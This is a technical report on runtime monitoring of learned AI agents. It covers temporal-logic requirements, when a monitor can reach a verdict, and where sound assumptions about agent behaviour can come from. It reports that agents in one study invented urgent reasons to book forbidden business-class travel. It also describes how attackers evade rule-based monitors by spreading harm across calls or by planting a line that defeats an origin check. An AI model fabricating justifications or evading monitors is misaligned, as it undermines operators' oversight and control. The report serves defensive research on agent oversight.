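# Where a runtime monitor of a learned AI agent can get trustworthy assumptions about the agent's behaviour

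## What does a runtime monitor of an AI agent decide, and why does it need assumptions?

Runtime verification means checking a system against a written requirement while the system runs. An engineer writes the requirement, usually as a formula, and a tool translates it into a small program called a monitor. The monitor reads the system's events one at a time and reports whether the run satisfies the requirement, violates it or has not yet settled it. Model checking examines every execution that a model of the system allows, whereas a monitor examines only one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) points out that a monitor therefore also works on a black box for which nobody has a model.

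AI agents are black boxes of this kind. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats static verification of a whole system as impractical once the system contains a large language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement. But a monitor only ever observes the beginning of a run. This is enough to decide some requirements, but others stay undecided however long the monitor observes, unless it can assume that certain behaviours cannot occur. Such assumptions are hard to justify when the system contains a neural network.

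### The agent loop and the trace it leaves

In this report, an agent is a learned model together with the software that lets it act in repeated steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An ordinary program, which Bolin calls the harness and this report calls the scaffold, surrounds the model. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model receives the prompt as tokens (integers that stand for fragments of text) and produces new tokens, which software turns back into text. That text is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a message to the user with no tool call, and one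 turn of conversation can contain hundreds of calls.

The action space is the set of actions the agent can technically request, which in Codex depends on the list of tools. The sandbox is the isolated computing environment that limits what those actions can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The policy is the learned part of the agent, which chooses the next action based on what the agent has observed.

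A run of the loop leaves a trace, which is a sequence of events. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as a tool name, its arguments, the result and the position in the run. Other designs collect more. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), for example, takes events from model calls, workflow steps, tools and the protocols that connect agents to each other. It also separates attempted actions from completed ones, a distinction that is easy to lose in a log. A model's statement that somebody approved an action is a separate kind of event, and it is not evidence of approval.

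### A refund agent and three requirements

Take a customer-service agent that can look up orders, request refunds and send messages. Its trace contains one event per step, from an alphabet Σ of five:

- *auth*: the customer has passed the identity check;
- *req*: a refund request has reached the refund tool;
- *done*: the payment system reports a refund as settled;
- *send*: the agent has sent a message;
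- *other*: anything else.

The operator has three requirements. R1 forbids any refund request before authentication. R2 requires that every *req* is eventually followed by *done*. R3 forbids customer data from reaching an outside address. The monitor can't observe a violation of R3 directly, because the trace records a leak only as a *send* event, which doesn't show whether the message gave customer data away.

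Requirements of this kind are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Each operator makes a statement about a position in a trace that continues without end:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the following position.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.
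- φ W ψ, "weak until": the same, except that ψ may never come, in which case φ has to hold forever.

"Until" carries most of the weight. A trace w satisfies φ U ψ at position i if there is a position k ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every l with i ≤ l < k. F φ is then short for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F¬φ. The three requirements become:

R1 = ¬req W auth

R2 = G(req → F done)

R3 = G ¬leak

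R1 resembles rules in published work. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) opens with a retail agent that must confirm the customer's identity by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a travel-booking rule of the same form, in which the agent must check the distance before it books. That rule also tracks the route, so a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The refund example omits such data, so R1 as written would let one customer's authentication cover another customer's refund, and R2 would let a single *done* count as the response to five requests. A deployed monitor would need customer and request numbers in its formulas, but adding them would not change what follows about verdicts.

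### What the events alone can settle

Bauer and colleagues give a monitor three possible verdicts. Let u be the finite trace so far, and let σ range over all infinite continuations of it, the set Σ^ω. The verdict on a requirement φ is

- satisfied, if uσ satisfies φ for every σ;
- violated, if uσ satisfies φ for no σ;
- undecided otherwise.

Satisfied and violated are final. No later event can overturn them, since the definition has already taken every later event into account.

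For R1 the monitor is a machine with three states. It starts in "undecided" and stays there through any number of *send*, *done* and *other* events. An *auth* moves it to "satisfied" for good; a *req* that comes first moves it to "violated" for good. So a premature refund request refutes R1 at a definite, finite point. If neither event ever comes, the verdict remains undecided throughout, even though the endless trace satisfies R1. (With the ordinary "until" in place of the weak one, that endless trace would count as a violation, yet the monitor would be the same machine, because no finite trace shows the difference.)

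Here, *req* means a request that reached the tool. If it meant any attempt, a premature refund request that the scaffold blocked would still be in the trace, and the monitor would correctly stay in "violated". A rule that blocks whenever there is a violation would then block every later refund, including proper ones. To avoid this, Ferrando recommends a separate gate that checks only whether the current request is permissible given what has actually taken effect.

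A requirement is monitorable if a verdict always remains within reach: for every finite trace u there is a finite continuation v such that the verdict on uv is satisfied or violated. In symbols, with [u ⊨ φ] for the verdict on φ after u:

∀u ∈ Σ* ∃v ∈ Σ*: [uv ⊨ φ] ≠ undecided.

Bauer and colleagues, who take the definition from Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, call a trace "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict, so a requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly traces. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that rival definitions classify even ordinary requirements differently. For instance, "failure never occurs and success is eventually reached" is monitorable under the definition above but not under some stricter ones. This report uses the no-ugly-traces definition, which is still current, for example in *A Formal Framework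 for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026). In AI safety, the "monitorability" of a language model's written reasoning commonly means something different, namely whether a reader of that text could detect misbehaviour.

R1 is monitorable, but R2 is not, because every finite trace u can continue in a way that satisfies R2 or in a way that violates it. If u is followed by *done* forever, every request in u is settled and no new request appears, so R2 holds. If u is followed by *req* forever, the new requests are never settled, so R2 fails. Both continuations are possible after every u, including the empty trace, so the monitor can never reach a verdict. Henzinger and Saraç (2020) give this argument in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* for the same formula, with acknowledgements in place of the refund agent's settlements.

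Both continuations are very unlikely, but under the definition every sequence of events is possible, and the monitor has no grounds for excluding any of them.

When an agent's run ends, the monitor can decide whether R2 was met. Elkoussy and Perez's system checks "eventually" rules only on the completed trace, because no prefix of it can refute them. Anand and colleagues block the agent's call to end the run while any obligation is unmet. Both approaches suit short tasks, but they help little with an agent that serves one customer after another and has no natural last event, or with refunds, which may settle days after the conversation ends. Blocking the closing call keeps the agent running but does not ensure that the payment system issues the refund.

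The other common repair is to add a deadline. A monitor can refute "Every *req* is followed by *done* within D events" as soon as D events pass after a *req* without a *done*. But this requirement is stricter than R2, and whoever picks D already relies on a belief about how quickly refunds settle.

R3 fails for another reason, which is that leaks do not show up in the trace. If they did, G ¬leak would be as easy to refute as R1, because the first leak would refute it. Suppose the trace reads *auth, send, other*. In one run that produces this trace, the message was an order confirmation to the customer, and in another it contained a link that carried the customer's home address to a stranger's server. The monitor receives the same three events in both runs, so any definite answer would be wrong or premature in at least one of them. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) work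 through a small system in which an error can occur at any step and never affects anything observable, so the monitor cannot reach a verdict however long it waits. Ferrando states the general condition that a monitor can be exact only if any two runs it cannot tell apart have the same correct answer.

If better logging recorded each message's destination and text in the trace, a monitor could at least compare addresses with a list. Deciding whether the text contains customer data, which may be paraphrased or encoded, requires a judgement about meaning. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) places such judgements outside what monitoring of event structure can do.

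### What agent monitors check in 2026

Deployed monitors mostly fall on the easy side of these distinctions. Kekatos and colleagues describe the defences that ship with tool-using agents as rule-based. A rule might forbid transfers above some amount, restrict the agent to tools that suit the task, or require the user's approval before any deletion. Each rule checks the pending call and perhaps a flag set earlier in the session. Attackers can evade such rules by spreading the harm over several calls that are each harmless alone.

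Research monitors use more of a run's history. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sources through an existing temporal monitor called MonPoly. The sources were AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and STAC, a collection of 483 multi-step attack chains. The monitor checked five general rules, all of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". At least one rule fired on 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also on 29.3% of 123 harmless runs and 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks. The rules discriminated poorly because the AgentDojo traces contain no approval events. Without those events, the rules flagged any risky action, which a list of keywords could have found. The rules discriminated better where the traces held more history, such as where a payee's account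 number had come from, but an attacker could write into that history too. One planted line defeated a simple check of origins on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that had produced it stopped this particular attack.

The rules in that study look only at the past, as do those of TemporalGuard, a system described in *SoK* that checks conversations with a language model. R1 is also such a rule, since "no request before authentication" means "at every request, check that an authentication came earlier". A monitor can decide these rules at the moment a decision is needed, without assuming anything about the future, which is probably why practice has settled on them.

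Several systems also act on the monitor's answer. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* checks a tool call while the model is still generating it, and samples again if the call would break a rule. Anand and colleagues compute in advance, for each stage of a procedure, which calls would make compliance impossible, then block those and suggest a better one. Elkoussy and Perez tested two interventions on seven models. Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five, while ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four. A call blocked with a warning goes through if the model repeats it with the same arguments, so the warning can change how often a model breaks a rule but can't rule out a violation.

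### Assumptions, and when they are sound

Henzinger and Saraç define an assumption as a set A of infinite traces that is assumed to contain the real run. The monitor then considers only continuations that stay inside A. Its verdict is "satisfied" if all of them satisfy the requirement and "violated" if none does. Ordinary monitoring is the special case A = Σ^ω, in which every infinite trace is possible. A smaller A leaves fewer continuations to consider, so the monitor can sometimes reach a verdict that it could not reach otherwise.

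Such a verdict is correct provided the real run belongs to A. Let T be the set of all traces that the real system, agent and surroundings together, can produce. The assumption is sound if T ⊆ A, that is, if it excludes nothing that can happen. A sound assumption may include any number of traces that never occur. These extra traces may prevent the monitor from reaching some verdicts, but they don't make any verdict wrong. The assumption Σ^ω is always sound but is useless for R2.

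Suppose the operator assumes G(req → X done), meaning that the refund tool settles every request at the very next event. Under this assumption, the monitor reports R2 as satisfied before the run begins. Then the payment service times out, the trace reads *req, other*, and the refund never arrives. The run violates R2 despite the "satisfied" verdict, because the monitor inferred correctly from an unsound assumption. In this case the observed events contradict the assumption, and *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a fourth verdict, out-of-model, to tell the operator that the observed run does not fit the monitor's assumptions.

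For R3, the traces in A have to include leaks that the monitor cannot observe. An assumption therefore helps with R3 only if it relates what the monitor can observe to what it cannot, as "no message can leave the company's network" does. Soundness then depends on whether the network actually blocks outgoing messages, which the monitor cannot establish by reading more of the trace.

### Why a neural policy supplies none

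With conventional software, an engineer can often get an assumption by reading the program. For example, if the only function that issues refunds begins by checking a login, then no trace contains *req* before *auth*. A neural policy has no such line of code. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of trained weights, and there is no specification of what they rule out. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that language models are stochastic and continually updated, and that an outside observer sees their outputs and perhaps a few probabilities, but not their internal reasoning. Because of the updates, an assumption established for last month's model may not hold for its replacement.

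Nothing compels the model to follow the written instructions in the prompt, so they are not a specification in the required sense. Anand and colleagues gave agents a travel manual that allowed business class only for urgent reasons, and the agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class.

There is also a mathematical obstacle. Anand and colleagues describe the policy as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over tool calls, which the model writes out token by token. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the standard softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero. The probability of a whole string x₁…xₙ after a history h is the product

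p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | h, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | h, x₁…xₙ₋₁),

and a product of positive numbers is positive. Rounding aside, then, every string has some chance of appearing, including the string that requests a refund for a customer who never logged in. Judged by the policy alone, all sequences of requests are possible, and the only assumption about them that is certain to be sound is the one that excludes nothing.

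Some strings do become impossible after a given prompt, because the software that draws the tokens often discards unlikely ones and can be set to pick the likeliest token every time. But the prompt contains emails, web pages and tool results that nobody has read in advance, and there is no practical way to list which prompts lead to which strings. A filter can also forbid particular calls outright, as one version of Anand and colleagues' system does by masking the tokens for those calls. That exclusion comes from the filter, whose code can be read, and not from the model.

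The other qualification is that "possible" covers very different probabilities. An operator can ignore a forbidden call of twenty tokens if each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the whole call then has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. But if a forbidden call has a probability of one in a million, a service that makes a million calls a day should expect it about once a day. The definition of soundness treats the two alike. Training can lower such probabilities. When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with compliance as part of the reward, its compliance on unfamiliar procedures rose by 17.5 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but it still does not establish a set of traces that the model cannot produce.

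A sound assumption smaller than Σ^ω therefore has to come from something other than the policy: the actions the agent is permitted to take, the program that calls the model, the sandbox, or formally verified components around the agent. Statistics of past runs are a fifth possible source, but they can only show that a behaviour has rarely happened so far, not that it cannot happen.

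## What does an assumption let a monitor decide that it could not decide before?

Suppose for now that the operator of the refund agent has a sound assumption A, wherever it came from. Henzinger and Saraç adapt the definition of monitorability to it. Let Pref(A) be the set of finite beginnings of traces in A. A requirement φ is monitorable under A if

for every s ∈ Pref(A) there is a finite r with sr ∈ Pref(A) such that the traces in A that begin with sr either all satisfy φ or all violate it.

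This differs from the ordinary definition in two ways. A verdict no longer has to be reachable after events that A excludes, which makes the condition easier to meet. But the continuation r must also stay inside A, which makes the condition harder to meet because the monitor can't rely on an excluded event to reach a verdict.

### A payment service that jams

R2 requires that a settlement eventually follows every refund request, and no finite trace decides it. Now suppose that the payment service handles one refund at a time and jams permanently if a second request arrives before the first has settled. In LTL this is

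A_jam = G(req → X(¬req W (done ∨ G ¬done))).

The inner part, G ¬done, holds once settlements have stopped for good. So after each *req*, no further *req* can occur until a *done* occurs or settlements have stopped for good. If a second *req* comes before any *done*, settlements must have stopped for good.

The example comes from Henzinger and Saraç, but their printed formula lacks the X. Without it, the formula is too strong under the usual reading of "weak until", which starts at the current position. The event there is a *req*, so ¬req fails at once and the right-hand side must hold immediately. No settlement could then follow any request, and a single *req* would refute R2. With the X, the formula matches the condition they describe in words.

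Under A_jam, the trace *req, req* refutes R2, because no *done* can follow the second request in any continuation the assumption allows. Any trace in Pref(A_jam) can be followed by two more requests in a row, so a verdict is always still possible and R2 is monitorable. The monitor only has to track whether a request is open. A *req* opens one, a *done* closes it, and a *req* that arrives while another is open permanently sets the verdict to "violated".

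This monitor still misses some violations. If a customer requests a refund that never arrives and nobody requests another, the trace *req, other, other, …* belongs to A_jam and violates R2, but the monitor never reaches a verdict. Monitorability guarantees only that some continuation would lead to a verdict. Henzinger and Saraç also define a stronger property, safety under A, which φ has if every trace in A that violates φ has a finite beginning that already refutes it. They prove that all such requirements are monitorable under A. They prove the same for requirements where every satisfying trace in A has a finite beginning that proves it, and for any combination of the two kinds with "and", "or" and "not".

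A different assumption makes R2 a safety property. Suppose that refunds settle within D events or never:

A_D = G(req → (F≤D done ∨ G ¬done)),

where F≤D means "within D events". The monitor can now report a violation once D events have passed since a request without a *done*, and it misses none. This looks like the repair that adds a deadline to the requirement, but here the requirement is still R2, and the belief about payment times sits in the assumption, where somebody can check it. A refund that arrives late is no breach of R2. It shows that the belief was wrong.

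An engineer can test before deployment whether a candidate assumption, if true, would make a requirement monitorable. Bollig proves that a program can decide this when the assumption is a finite-state model of the system, even if some events are unobservable. The program builds a finite graph of what an observer could know after each possible sequence of observations, then checks whether every reachable node has a path to a node with a verdict.

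### Inferring events that the trace does not contain

For R3, the assumption has to connect leaks, which the trace doesn't show, to events that it does show. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, supply such an assumption as a model K of the whole system, hidden parts included. Let L_K(u) be the set of infinite runs of K that agree with the observations u. The verdict on φ is then

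- conditionally true, if L_K(u) is not empty and every run in it satisfies φ;
- conditionally false, if L_K(u) is not empty and every run in it violates φ;
- out-of-model, if L_K(u) is empty;
- inconclusive otherwise.

"Conditionally" means that the verdict is correct if K is correct. The definition must exclude the empty set because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. Without this exclusion, a monitor whose model had failed could report both "true" and "false". *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* proves, for the real-time version, that later observations can change a conditional verdict only to out-of-model.

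To compute the verdict, the monitor keeps two sets of states that K could be in now, one for runs that will satisfy φ and one for runs that will violate it. After each observation, the monitor advances both sets by one step and removes the states that don't fit the observation. If only the first set still contains a state from which an infinite run is possible, the verdict is conditionally true. If only the second does, the verdict is conditionally false.

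Cimatti and colleagues illustrate this with a water heater. The temperature starts at 0. While the heater is on, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step to a maximum of 100, where it stays. While the heater is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step to a minimum of 0. A switch command turns the heater on from the next step, and only a fault turns it off, after which it stays off. The monitor observes the temperature and the switch command, but not the fault or whether the heater is on. The requirement is that after every switch command the temperature eventually reaches 100. This has the same form as R2, so without the model the monitor can't decide it from any finite trace.

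Suppose the command comes at the start and the readings are 0, 20 and 10. The rise to 20 means the heater was on, and the fall to 10 means it then went off. Only a fault can turn it off, and a fault is permanent, so the temperature can never reach 100. The verdict is conditionally false after three readings, although the monitor never observed the fault.

The inference is only as reliable as the model, and this model contains a small error because the modeller forgot that the last rise before 100 degrees may be less than 10 degrees. When the water in a healthy heater reaches 95 degrees, the rule requires it to rise by at least 10 degrees in the next step, but it can't exceed 100, so K has no run in which the heater is on at that moment. The monitor has to conclude that the heater is off, that a fault has occurred and that the requirement has failed. Any reading strictly between 90 and 100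 while the water is heating has this effect. When the water reaches 100 one step later, that reading contradicts the model and the verdict changes to out-of-model, but the monitor has already raised a false alarm about a working heater.

Suppose every leak by the refund agent passes through a mail gateway that logs outgoing messages. An empty log then shows that no leak has happened so far, but an entry doesn't show that one has, since most outgoing messages are harmless. To report R3 as violated, the monitor needs an observable event that can happen only after a leak, just as the heater's temperature can fall only after a fault. Mail arriving at the address in a decoy customer record could be such an event, if the address receives mail only after somebody has leaked it.

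Evidence of a hidden event can also build up over several observations. The real-time study models a conveyor belt on which a healthy station takes 8 to 10 time units per item and a faulty one takes 7 to 9. The monitor receives only an approximate time for each event. In one example, the first item starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10, which fits both a healthy and a faulty station. The second stops between 16 and 18, but a healthy belt could not have started it before time 11 or finished it before 19, so there must have been a fault. In 93 of 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, the monitor detected the fault after only two observations, but in the slowest run it needed 77. An assumption that makes a hidden event detectable may therefore reveal it too late to limit the damage much.

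A monitor can handle missing data in a similar way. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022), a monitor checks that a processor's load, summed over the last three readings, does not exceed 15. The first reading is lost, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. If the monitor may assume that the lost reading was between 1 and 5, the first three sums are at most 5, 9 and 14, all within the limit. The fourth sum, 4 + 5 + 7 = 16, does not include the lost reading, so the monitor can detect this violation without the assumption.

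A monitor that stores only ranges misses this violation. It records the third sum as "between 10 and 14", adds 7, subtracts a lost value "between 1 and 5", and gets a range from 12 to 20. Kallwies and colleagues instead keep the lost value as a symbol x, so the fourth sum is x + 9 + 7 − x, which equals 16 whatever x is. The monitor therefore needs an assumption about x to reach verdicts on the first three sums, but not on the fourth.

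### Earlier verdicts and smaller monitors

Assumptions can also let a monitor decide a requirement earlier than it could without them. Cimatti and colleagues require the heater to bring the water to 100 degrees within seven steps of a switch command. An ordinary monitor can report a missed deadline at step 7. Suppose the heater is off when the command comes and then heats as slowly as the model allows, so that the readings from step 0 to step 4 are 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30. At step 3, a monitor that assumes the model is correct cannot yet rule out success, because four rises of 20 degrees, the most the model allows per step, would take the water from 20 to exactly 100. At step 4, three more rises can take it from 30 to at most 90, so the monitor reports the violation three steps early, when an operator might still be able to act.

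How often an assumption lets a monitor decide early depends on how tightly it limits the future. In an experiment in the real-time study, a system completes ten tasks in order, with 50 to 100 time units between completions, and the tenth must come within 675 units of the first. When the seventh task completes, the remaining three need between 150 and 300 units. The system is then certain to meet the deadline if 375 units or fewer have passed since the first completion, and certain to miss it if more than 525 have passed. Out of 1,000 random runs, the monitor reached a verdict before the tenth completion in 522 with the assumption and in 33 without it. The experimenters generated all the runs from the assumption, so these figures show the benefit of an assumption that is guaranteed to hold.

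Fourth, an assumption can reduce the memory a monitor needs. Suppose that at every moment the number of settled refunds must not exceed the number approved, which in turn must not exceed the number requested. The monitor needs two counters, one for each gap, but only one if it may assume that approvals never exceed requests. Henzinger and Saraç prove more generally that for every k there is a requirement that takes k counters to monitor, and for every ℓ up to k there is an assumption under which k − ℓ are enough. Checking that assumption at runtime takes ℓ counters, so if a second monitor has to check it, the two monitors together still use k. The assumption reduces the total only if something other than counting guarantees it.

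Assumptions can also make monitors need more time or memory. On a laptop, Cimatti and colleagues' algorithms took between 0.9 and 13 seconds to check the two heater requirements against three readings. In the real-time study, the monitor usually produces an answer within microseconds, but when the automaton representing the assumption had 14,336 locations (states), the slowest answer took 1.3 seconds. In Kallwies and colleagues' method, every lost reading adds an unknown to the formulas. Kallwies and colleagues show how to keep memory constant if all the data are true-or-false values or if all the equations are linear, but prove that this is impossible in general for specifications that mix the two.

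### When a stronger assumption makes a requirement undecidable

Excluding more behaviour can hurt the monitor. Henzinger and Saraç give an example that matters for agents because it involves a blocked action. The requirement is "*a* never happens, and from some point on only *c* happens", or G ¬a ∧ F G c, where *a* is, say, the deletion of a customer record and *c* is an idle step. With no assumption, the requirement is monitorable, because a deletion is possible after any trace and would refute it.

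Now the operator adds a wrapper to the scaffold that blocks every deletion, so the assumption G ¬a is sound. The requirement then reduces to the agent eventually staying idle. Any finite trace can continue with idle steps forever, which satisfies this, or with some other activity forever, which violates it. The wrapper makes the agent safer, but it also rules out deletion, which was the only finite evidence against the requirement, so the monitor can never reach a verdict.

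By installing the wrapper, the operator has lost only the verdict on runs with deletions, which can no longer occur. Runs without deletions were undecided before and still are. The real-time study proves that, on any given observation, a stronger assumption never turns a decided verdict back to undecided. The example shows that the monitor never had a way to judge the second half of the requirement, and that the possibility of a deletion had hidden this. It would be better to split the requirement in two. "Never delete" is then satisfied from the start because of the wrapper, and "eventually stay idle" clearly needs its own assumption.

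Blocking two events can also make a requirement unmonitorable when blocking either one alone would not, and a team that checks its safeguards one at a time would miss this. Henzinger and Saraç construct a requirement that stays monitorable if one wrapper blocks *a* or another blocks *b*, but not if both do, because each event serves as evidence when the other is unavailable.

R1, which forbids refund requests before authentication, does not have this problem. It is a safety property without any assumption, and Henzinger and Saraç show that safety properties remain safety properties, and hence monitorable, under every stronger assumption. For other requirements that are monitorable under the old assumption, they show that three conditions are together sufficient for the requirement to remain monitorable under the new one: the new assumption removes only traces that violate the requirement;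 some finite continuation always settles whether a run will stay inside the new assumption; and in any run that leaves the new assumption, an earlier event has already refuted the requirement. The wrapper fails the third condition because the deletion that would leave the assumption is also the first evidence against the requirement.

### Combining two assumptions

An operator may not know which of two assumptions, A or B, is true. The cautious choice is to assume their union A ∪ B, which is sound if either is. But a requirement can be monitorable under A and under B but not under A ∪ B.

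Suppose two payment services, *a* and *b*, settle refunds, and at least one of them must keep settling refunds forever (G F a ∨ G F b). The event *c* is a failover, a switch to backup equipment. Under assumption A, *a* keeps settling refunds forever after any failover. Under assumption B, *b* always stops at some point, and after a failover *a* does too. At the first failover, a monitor that relies on A reports "satisfied" and a monitor that relies on B reports "violated". A monitor that relies on the union of A and B can report neither, because both outcomes remain possible after any finite sequence of later settlements, since a service that will eventually stop can settle any number of refunds first.

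The problem is that A and B can lead to contradictory verdicts. Henzinger and Saraç therefore call A and B compatible for a requirement if no trace that proves the requirement under one assumption can be extended to a trace that refutes it under the other, or vice versa. If A and B are compatible for the requirement and it is monitorable under each of them, it is also monitorable under their union.

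The two assumptions about the refund service are compatible with respect to R2. Under either one, another request may always come and never settle, so the monitor can never report "satisfied" and the assumptions can't lead to opposite verdicts. With their union, the operator doesn't have to know whether the service jams or only gives up on slow refunds, but the monitor may have to report a violation later. After *req, req*, A_D still allows a settlement within the next D events, so the monitor has to wait until D events have passed without one. Both assumptions then exclude any later settlement, and the monitor can report the violation.

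### Some assumption works for every requirement

Henzinger and Saraç also prove that for every requirement there is an assumption that makes it monitorable, and they give three ways to construct one. The first removes from the set of all traces those that violate the requirement without finite proof, so that every remaining violation can be detected at some point. The second removes the traces that satisfy the requirement without finite proof. The third keeps only the traces that reach a point after which a verdict always remains possible.

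For R2, all three are useless. No finite trace refutes R2, so the first construction removes every violating trace and leaves R2 itself as the assumption. The monitor then reports "satisfied" before the first event, because the assumption is the requirement it was supposed to check. The second construction removes every satisfying trace, so the monitor reports "violated" just as early. The third removes every trace, and the resulting assumption is never sound because no run belongs to the empty set. Henzinger and Saraç derive the same results for the requirement that some event happens infinitely often.

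The constructions can do better when finite traces carry some information. One of Henzinger and Saraç's examples requires that the system reboots at some point, and that either every request gets an acknowledgement or the first request comes before any acknowledgement. The third construction produces the assumption that a request comes and that no acknowledgement precedes it. This assumption guarantees the second part of the requirement, so the monitor can decide that the whole requirement is met once it observes a reboot. An engineer might well be able to confirm the ordering from the code that sends acknowledgements, but not that a request will ever come.

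But the constructions use only the requirement and no information about the system, so they can't establish that an assumption is true. An operator who searches for any assumption that produces a verdict will always find one, and may not recognise that it is circular. The belief that every refund settles at the next event, G(req → X done), is circular because every trace that fits it satisfies R2. A verdict that arrives before the first event is a warning sign, because it can't depend on the trace. A_jam and A_D each contain both traces that satisfy R2 and traces that violate it, so the monitor has to observe the run to tell which kind it is.

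Henzinger and Saraç name three possible sources of assumptions: knowledge of the monitored system, knowledge of its environment, and another monitor connected to it. For R2, somebody has to check the payment service's code or operating records to find out whether the service jams after a second request.

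## What can be assumed from the actions the agent is allowed to take?

The operator can't control how the payment service handles a second request, but can limit the agent's own actions. A model acts only by requesting tool calls, which the scaffold runs, and the operator decides which tools exist. If the refund agent has no refund tool, the operator may want to assume that *req* never occurs. Whether this is sound depends on what enforces the list of tools and what the remaining tools can do.

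### How software enforces an action space

Enforcement starts with the list of tools that the scaffold sends to the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, each tool has a name, a description and a machine-readable schema that defines its arguments and their types.

The list of allowed tools doesn't restrict the agent by itself, because it is only part of the model's prompt and the model can still write the name of a tool that isn't on it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that checks every tool call against a formal policy before it runs. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the gate stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 551 were invalid regardless of the policy, nearly all because telecom agents tried to use tools that belonged to the customer's device.

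The dispatcher, the part of the scaffold that runs the tools, enforces the list of allowed tools. It compares the requested name with the functions it can run and returns an error if none matches. An engineer can read this code to check whether any branch leads to a refund. If none does, no call reaches a refund tool, whatever the model outputs.

Grammar-constrained generation acts earlier, while the model is still writing. A grammar defines which strings are well-formed calls. Before each new token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed call and rules out the rest. If V is the set of permitted tokens after a history h and the partial text u, the model's distribution p becomes

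q(x | h, u) = p(x | h, u) / Σ_{y∈V} p(y | h, u) if x ∈ V, and 0 otherwise.

A filter on the model's output can set the probability of any token that would break a tool's schema to zero, which the softmax function alone never does. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* relies on such a filter to guarantee that the tool's name is valid and the arguments match the schema. Without the filter, the model might write the text "two" where a booking system needs the number 2.

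The dispatcher stops calls the agent attempts from taking effect, and the grammar prevents the agent from attempting them. Because *req* means a request that reached the refund tool, the dispatcher alone justifies assuming that *req* never occurs.

Typed arguments narrow the action space further, but some of the schema's limits may not be enforced. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most of the company's helper libraries remove numeric limits from a schema before sending it and add them to the field's description instead. Only some helpers check the limits afterwards. A schema that caps refunds at $100 therefore doesn't stop the model from requesting $5,000, so the application has to check the amount itself. OpenAI's main interface falls back to "best-effort" calls if the schema doesn't meet strict mode's requirements and the developer hasn't explicitly set strict mode.

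The agent's list of tools can also change during a run. OpenAI's newer models can search a larger catalogue and load tools from it. A sound assumption then has to allow for every tool in the catalogue, including those the agent hasn't loaded yet.

### What a smaller set of events settles

Suppose enforcement works and only the events in a subset Σ′ of Σ can occur. The assumption is then the set of all infinite traces over Σ′. Because a missing event never happens, the operator can replace it with "false" in the requirement and simplify:

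- R2 without *req* is G(false → F done), which every trace satisfies.
- R2 without *done* is G(req → F false), which is the same as G ¬req.

If the agent has no refund tool, the monitor reports both R1 and R2 as satisfied before the first event, since no refund request can come too early and no refund can go missing. These verdicts aren't circular, because the evidence for them is the dispatcher's code, but they aren't very informative, because they hold simply because the agent can't request a refund.

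If *done* can't occur, the monitor stays undecided until the first *req* and then reports a violation. But the operator can't rule out *done* through the list of tools, because *done* comes from the payment system. The assumption would suit a test environment with no payment system.

If *done* and *req* both remain, R2 is as undecidable as before, because even with *send* or *other* removed, the run could still continue with *done* forever or *req* forever.

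A gate can do more than a fixed list, because it can permit an action at one moment and refuse it at another. However, it can only prevent events, and R2 requires one to happen. Suppose the gate refuses a second refund request while the first is open. An open refund may still settle, after which the agent may stay idle forever, or it may never settle. If no refund is open, the agent may request one that never settles. The monitor can't rule out either outcome at any point, so R2 remains undecidable. (The assumption A_jam looks similar, but it lets the second request through, and that request is what proves the service has jammed.)

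Limiting the total number of requests works better. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor whose rules can include the number of calls to a tool. If a gate allows at most k refund requests per run, R2 is certain to hold once a *done* follows the k-th request, because no new request can occur and R2 as written lets one *done* answer all earlier requests. The agent can always make all k requests and have the last refund settle, so a verdict always remains possible and R2 is monitorable. The monitor still can't report a violation, because a refund could always settle later, and it stays undecided in runs with fewer than k requests.

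### A limit on the number of steps

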